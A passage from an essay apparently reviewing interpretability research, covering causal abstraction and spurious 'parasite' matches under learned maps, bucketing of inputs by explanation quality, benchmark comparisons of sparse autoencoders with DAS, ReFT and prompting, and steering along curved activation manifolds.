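In their philosophical paper, whose writing Icard led, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and place it in an older debate. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a computation only means that a system's states can be paired with the computation's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem strengthens the old argument because its pairings respect interventions and so appear to meet Chalmers's requirement.

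They are inclined to treat a match under some one-to-one map as sufficient for implementation rather than tighten the definition, even though they had introduced it only as a necessary condition. They reason that the map lets researchers control the network through concepts they understand, which is what a good explanation provides on a leading account of causal explanation. If such a map exists for every network that performs the task, they say, we could see this as good news.

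In their own example, a circuit for the same-or-different task stores B1 (whether the first pair matches) in one part and the finished answer in another, and its output copies the answer. No part stores B2 (whether the second pair matches), but we can work it out from B1 and the answer. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. Re-describing the circuit in terms of B1 and B2 is one-to-one, so by their standard the circuit still implements the algorithm that computes B1 and B2 and then compares them. But intervening on B1 in the re-described circuit means changing the rule the original circuit uses to compute its answer.

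Geiger and his co-authors recognise that many people will be reluctant to say that this circuit implements the algorithm. They attribute this reluctance to a second purpose of explanation, predicting what a system will do on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we expect the child to manage with arrows pointing up and down as well. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system's own processing assigns new inputs to the right variables. For prediction, they want stricter maps, and they suggest that a preference for linear ones "can perhaps be motivated in this way".

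As evidence, they cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), two of whom, Icard and Christopher Potts, are Geiger's regular collaborators. By their account, Huang's group found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task, where other prediction methods could struggle. One task was to say whether a price lies between two limits, and a variant gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. This supports the claim that linear matches can be useful for prediction, but it cannot show that non-linear ones are worse, since the study used only linear maps.

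An experiment by Sutter and colleagues provides part of the missing comparison. Their maps for indirect object identification did well on unseen sentences of the same kind as the training data, but a map trained on one set of names had low IIA when tested on another. Changing the names exposed a problem that an ordinary held-out test had not, much as changing the prompts exposed the accidental match in the random copy of Alpaca.

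The reply therefore has some empirical support. But if a perfect match counts as implementation under any map, we learn little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm beyond the fact that it gets the answers right. The more interesting claim is then that the match predicts new behaviour, which researchers have to test separately. Linearity is at best a rule of thumb for finding such matches, and Geiger has helped to find curved representations that don't follow it.

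### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem either. In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues describe "parasite features". A language model should write "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Suppose someone claims that the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender, writing "is" for men and "are" for women. The claim is absurd, but with the right linear map, the swaps can produce the results it predicts.

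An activation might have two coordinates. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second determines the verb: the model writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. The man sentence gives (−1,−1) and the woman sentence gives (1,−1). A general linear map can read a difference along one direction and write it along another. If it reads the gender coordinate, where the two sentences differ by 2, and adds 2·(1,1) to the man sentence's activation, the result is (1,1) and the model writes "are". Gender then seems to control the verb, although the model's own choice of verb doesn't depend on gender.

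A rotation, as in DAS, must read and write along the same direction, so the trick is harder but still possible. Swapping along (1,1)/√2 moves the man sentence only to (0,0), on the border between "is" and "are". If the two genders were at −3 and 3 instead, the swap would give (0,2) and the model would write "are". Sutter and his co-authors prove that, with linear maps, a parasite exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Their result for rotations also requires the separation to be large compared with the range of the steering direction.

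This example differs from the illusion that Makelov and his co-authors described, in which the steering direction was dormant on ordinary inputs and the other direction had to lie in the null space. Here the model normally uses the steering direction for the verb's number, and it may also use the gender direction, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". The defence that null spaces are harmless therefore doesn't help. The match is spurious because it joins two concepts that the model processes separately.

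The researchers tested the gender example on several models, using a rotation followed by a small linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, this combination changed the odds of the two verb forms by a factor of about 17 at the best layer, while a rotation alone changed them by a factor of about 8. In GPT2-medium, both methods changed the odds by a factor of about 12. Rotations may therefore have found parasites there as well, but the researchers leave that question open.

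Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so they also tested a case from a published interpretability benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a one. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, swapping in the source's value for this variable should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible map found a match at layer 20.

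Three checks suggest that the match was spurious:

- The same procedure could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy in each case. No sensible algorithm for addition does that.
- Deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%.
- The direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output. For a real feature, agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the two could line up.

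The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The first check is the most convincing, because it shows that the map would have appeared to confirm many false hypotheses just as readily. But Llama may still compute a carry somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

These results also complicate the appeal to prediction, because a map can transfer to new words and still be a parasite. In a further test, the researchers made a noun's topic (entertainment or food) appear to control whether Llama judged a review positive or negative. The effect persisted on nouns and adjectives absent from training, and it changed the odds by a factor of about 37. Checking Llama's ordinary behaviour would expose this parasite, since Llama doesn't normally judge reviews by topic. The carry is a harder case because the proposed algorithm gets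 ordinary sums right.

These objections all concern maps that researchers learn from data. They are much weaker against swaps of whole activations, which involve no learned direction to exploit. The main evidence for lookbacks in Llama-3-70B comes from such swaps.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

The concern so far has been that a high IIA may mean too little. Geiger's more recent work deals with middling scores. One example is the IIA of 0.78 in Li and colleagues' logic task, "(A and B) or C", where a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer tracked C instead.

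Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. A subspace holding only C would then score about 0.81, which looks like a partial success. If C is true in the source, the answer there is true, and swapping in C makes the base's answer true as well, so the swap passes. If C is false in the source, the swap passes only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time.

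Their bucketing method separates such cases without anyone first guessing the reason. The researchers keep only inputs that the model gets right and treat each as a point in a graph. They link two points if swaps in both directions give the output that the algorithm predicts. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

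In the logic task, this produced two groups of inputs, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. Swaps succeeded within each group but often failed between them, which suggested that "A and B" was the missing variable. When the researchers added it to the algorithm and repeated the procedure at an earlier site, the inputs split again, this time by the value of A. They concluded that the model computes "A and B" first and then combines it with C. The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" gives the same answers on every input, so the model's behaviour alone could not have shown which formula it computes.

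Success within a group can be easy to achieve, however. Whenever "A and B" is true, the final answer is true, so the algorithm predicts "true" for every swap in that group. The same problem affects a test in Llama-3.1-8B, where a subspace trained to hold a city's language had an overall IIA of only 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so these high scores don't show that the subspace holds language in general. Li and his co-authors conclude that the subspace distinguishes only a few large languages.

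A test on lists gives more informative groups. When Gemma-2-2B had to retrieve an item from a list of ten, only 24% of input pairs were linked under the hypothesis that the model looks items up by position. The well-explained group was mostly questions about the first three items and the last one, which reproduces the earlier finding that positional lookup works near the ends of a list. A classifier using only the item's position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one using features from inside the model reached 98%.

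Bucketing still needs a proposed algorithm and a candidate site, and Li and his co-authors tested it mostly on single variables. It also would not catch a parasite that works on nearly every input, because almost all pairs of inputs would be linked into one large group that appears well explained.

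## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler and causal methods

DAS can only find a variable that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither labels nor a hypothesis. It learns directions, called features, from activations on ordinary text. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, often by having a language model read the passages that activate it. If this worked well, an SAE could find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

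Geiger co-wrote four comparisons of SAEs with other methods in 2024 and 2025. Each included DAS or a version of ReFT, methods he also helped create.

### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a method can find the part of a model's activation that holds one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Paris is in, and no others, such as the language spoken there. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

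Suppose a method proposes a "continent" feature. Researchers give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and set the feature to the value it takes on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should answer "Asia". They make the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to its value in the source sentence (here, the one about Tokyo). The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. Swapping everything gives a low isolation score and swapping nothing gives a low cause score, so the benchmark ranks methods by the average of the two, called the disentangle score.

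The model was Llama2-7B, and the swaps were at the last token of the entity's name. These are the disentangle scores at each method's best layer, in percent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
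| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS, which the paper introduced, adds a training penalty whenever a swap changes an attribute it should have left alone. It still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the entanglement is probably in Llama itself.

The SAE was at a disadvantage here that was unrelated to its features, because the features to swap were selected with a classifier, based on how well they predicted the attribute, whereas the neuron and DAS methods were trained directly on the results of swaps.

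*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later used a second network that reads a description of the attribute and selects both the tokens and the subspace to swap. This raised the average score on Llama3-8B from 76.0 with multi-task DAS to 84.7, using about 2.4 times the compute. The second network often read a city's attribute from one token and wrote it to another. When the researchers trained it to treat the base and source inputs alike, the average fell to 76.9. Much of the gain therefore depended on treating the two inputs differently, which ordinary DAS can't do.

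Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, compared SAEs with neurons on more equal terms. For each of four public SAEs, they used the results of swaps to train a mask that selected the features holding a city's country or its continent. They trained a mask over neurons in the same way. The test used only 40 cities, all of which had one-token names and were cities the model could recall facts about.

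At layer 1, DAS had a disentangle score of 94 for changing the country, and neurons scored 71. OpenAI's SAE scored 73, two SAEs from Apollo scored 54 and 59, and one by Joseph Bloom scored 43. At layer 5, OpenAI's SAE scored 70, slightly below the neurons' 73, and the other SAEs scored lower. The DAS score shows that separate linear subspaces for country and continent exist in GPT-2, so an SAE with the right directions could have matched it.

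Even the neurons' score of 71 is weak. The mask swapped 89% of them, which gave the right country 96% of the time but the right continent only 46%. Some of the SAEs also damaged the model even without a swap. When the researchers replaced the activation at layer 1 with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities' countries with OpenAI's SAE, 56% with Bloom's and 1% with one of Apollo's. A low score may therefore reflect poor reconstruction as much as badly chosen directions.

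### Locating the variables of an algorithm

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from stored facts, such as the attributes of cities, to variables that a model computes as it runs, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The hypothesis is that the model first determines the answer's position, say third on the list, and then looks up the letter printed there. If the right answer is third in the base and first in the source, swapping in the source's position should make the model give the first letter on the base's list.

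The benchmark again used masks trained on swaps to select neurons or SAE features, this time with the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. The table gives selected results as IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, questions about colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
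| Answer position, school science, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| City's continent, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carrying a one, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

Mueller and colleagues write that DAS consistently does best, which is true of almost all the averages but not of every result at the best layer. In Gemma, for instance, swapping the whole activation at the best layer moved the final answer to a science question 100% of the time, compared with 94% for DAS.

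SAE features were generally no better than neurons, even though the masks over both had the same supervision. This result is more damaging to SAEs than the comparison with DAS, because an SAE is supposed to improve on neurons as a unit of analysis. Defenders of SAEs can fairly object to the DAS comparison, since DAS is supervised and trains on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a ceiling for unsupervised methods rather than an equal competitor.

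No method convincingly found the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may not have one, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition held on the same benchmark later that year, reports that methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better. Because unrestricted non-linear maps can make any algorithm fit, such methods need to be tested on new kinds of input before their higher scores count as evidence of better explanations.

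### Detecting and steering concepts

People also use SAEs to recognise when a concept is present in a text and to make a model talk about it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had at least one SAE feature that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

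The detection test uses AUROC to measure how reliably a method scores texts with the concept higher than texts without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

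One competitor, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Another, ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, also learns a single direction w. It detects the concept by computing ReLU(h·w) for each activation h, and steers by adding a multiple of w. It is trained to make responses with the concept more likely, with a penalty that keeps most detection scores near zero.

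| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

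Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first on detection, just ahead of prompting, which here means asking another language model whether the concept is present. The SAE was far behind until the researchers used the training examples to choose a better feature for each concept, which raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE contained many useful features under the wrong labels. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so this test doesn't require a deep representation of the concept.

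Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning, and only ReFT-r1 came close to them. Choosing the SAE feature with labels did not help. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, which shows even more clearly that a method can read activations well and still be poor at changing them. Prompting also gained most from scale. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger model. These results give little reason to prefer an SAE to someone who only wants control, although a prompt explains nothing about the model's internals.

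Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatically generated labels, which tend to describe particular words instead of more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely active in others. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they fixed the feature at a high value and added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, which avoids the kind of damage Chaudhary and Geiger saw in GPT-2.

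On the larger Gemma model, features from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Skipping the check on the features' effects made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching features to labels better.

This corrects AxBench in a limited way. Wu and colleagues chose concepts first and tested how well an SAE could steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the whole SAE and kept the concepts it represented best. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts, so these were probably easier, and the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts instead. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, which the AxBench average had hidden, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept someone needs.

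The 2026 result therefore narrows the gap on steering, but the evidence against using SAEs to locate known variables still holds. These tests all begin with a list of concepts, so none of them measures how often an SAE reveals something nobody had thought to look for. Researchers built SAEs mainly to make such discoveries, and they cannot use DAS for this because it requires a hypothesis.

### Curves instead of directions

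Geiger has since explained what SAEs miss in more geometrical terms. He opened Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* in May 2026 by arguing that the shapes of networks' activations mirror the structure of the world. For example, activations for the days of the week form a circle, and the tree of life appears in the representations of genomic models.

In this view, SAEs remain useful but break such shapes into fragments. An SAE describes each activation with a few features, so it can cover a curve by using a separate feature for each stretch. A researcher might then find one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, with nothing in the list of features to show that they are adjacent days.

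Bhalla and colleagues argue that a network's behaviour comes from computations over these structures, and that researchers need to understand representation and computation together. In Llama, for example, the months form a loop, but the model does month arithmetic by ordinary addition instead of counting around the loop.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), including Geiger as one of the senior authors, tested whether the curves matter for behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as "What is four months after January?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The probabilities also have a shape, because when the model answers "Friday", it gives most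 of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

They then moved the activation from one answer to another, such as from Monday to Thursday, in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any day. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs over the whole path, so lower is better.

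| Concept | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve was 2.8 times better. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would move the output smoothly from one answer to the next. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, though the fit was only moderate when the answers were ages (an R² of 0.47, against 0.24 for the line).

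The method extends to surfaces. In one experiment, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. The model's activations came to lie on a curved sheet. Steering along one of the sheet's two coordinates moved the predicted position in the corresponding direction on the grid and hardly changed it in the other direction.

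These are good reasons to think the curves are more than a by-product of training. But both kinds of path end at the same place, so the scores measure how natural the intermediate outputs are, which may not matter to someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. The main experiments don't include SAEs, so they cannot show that SAEs steer worse. The method also requires knowing the order of the days or letters in advance, whereas SAEs were attractive because they don't need labels. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, or variables in the middle of a computation.

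They also offer the curves as a partial solution to the problem of unrestricted maps. The curves are fitted to the model's natural activations, not tuned to make swaps succeed, so a successful intervention along one is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the search. This restriction seems better motivated to me than linearity, although nobody has yet proved that it excludes the spurious cases.

Individual neurons, the simplest unit, are also still worth considering, since selected neurons matched or beat SAE features in most of the benchmark comparisons. But a neuron can have a readable meaning without representing an entire concept. In GPT-2, the selected neurons did far worse than DAS at changing the country the model associated with a city without changing the continent.
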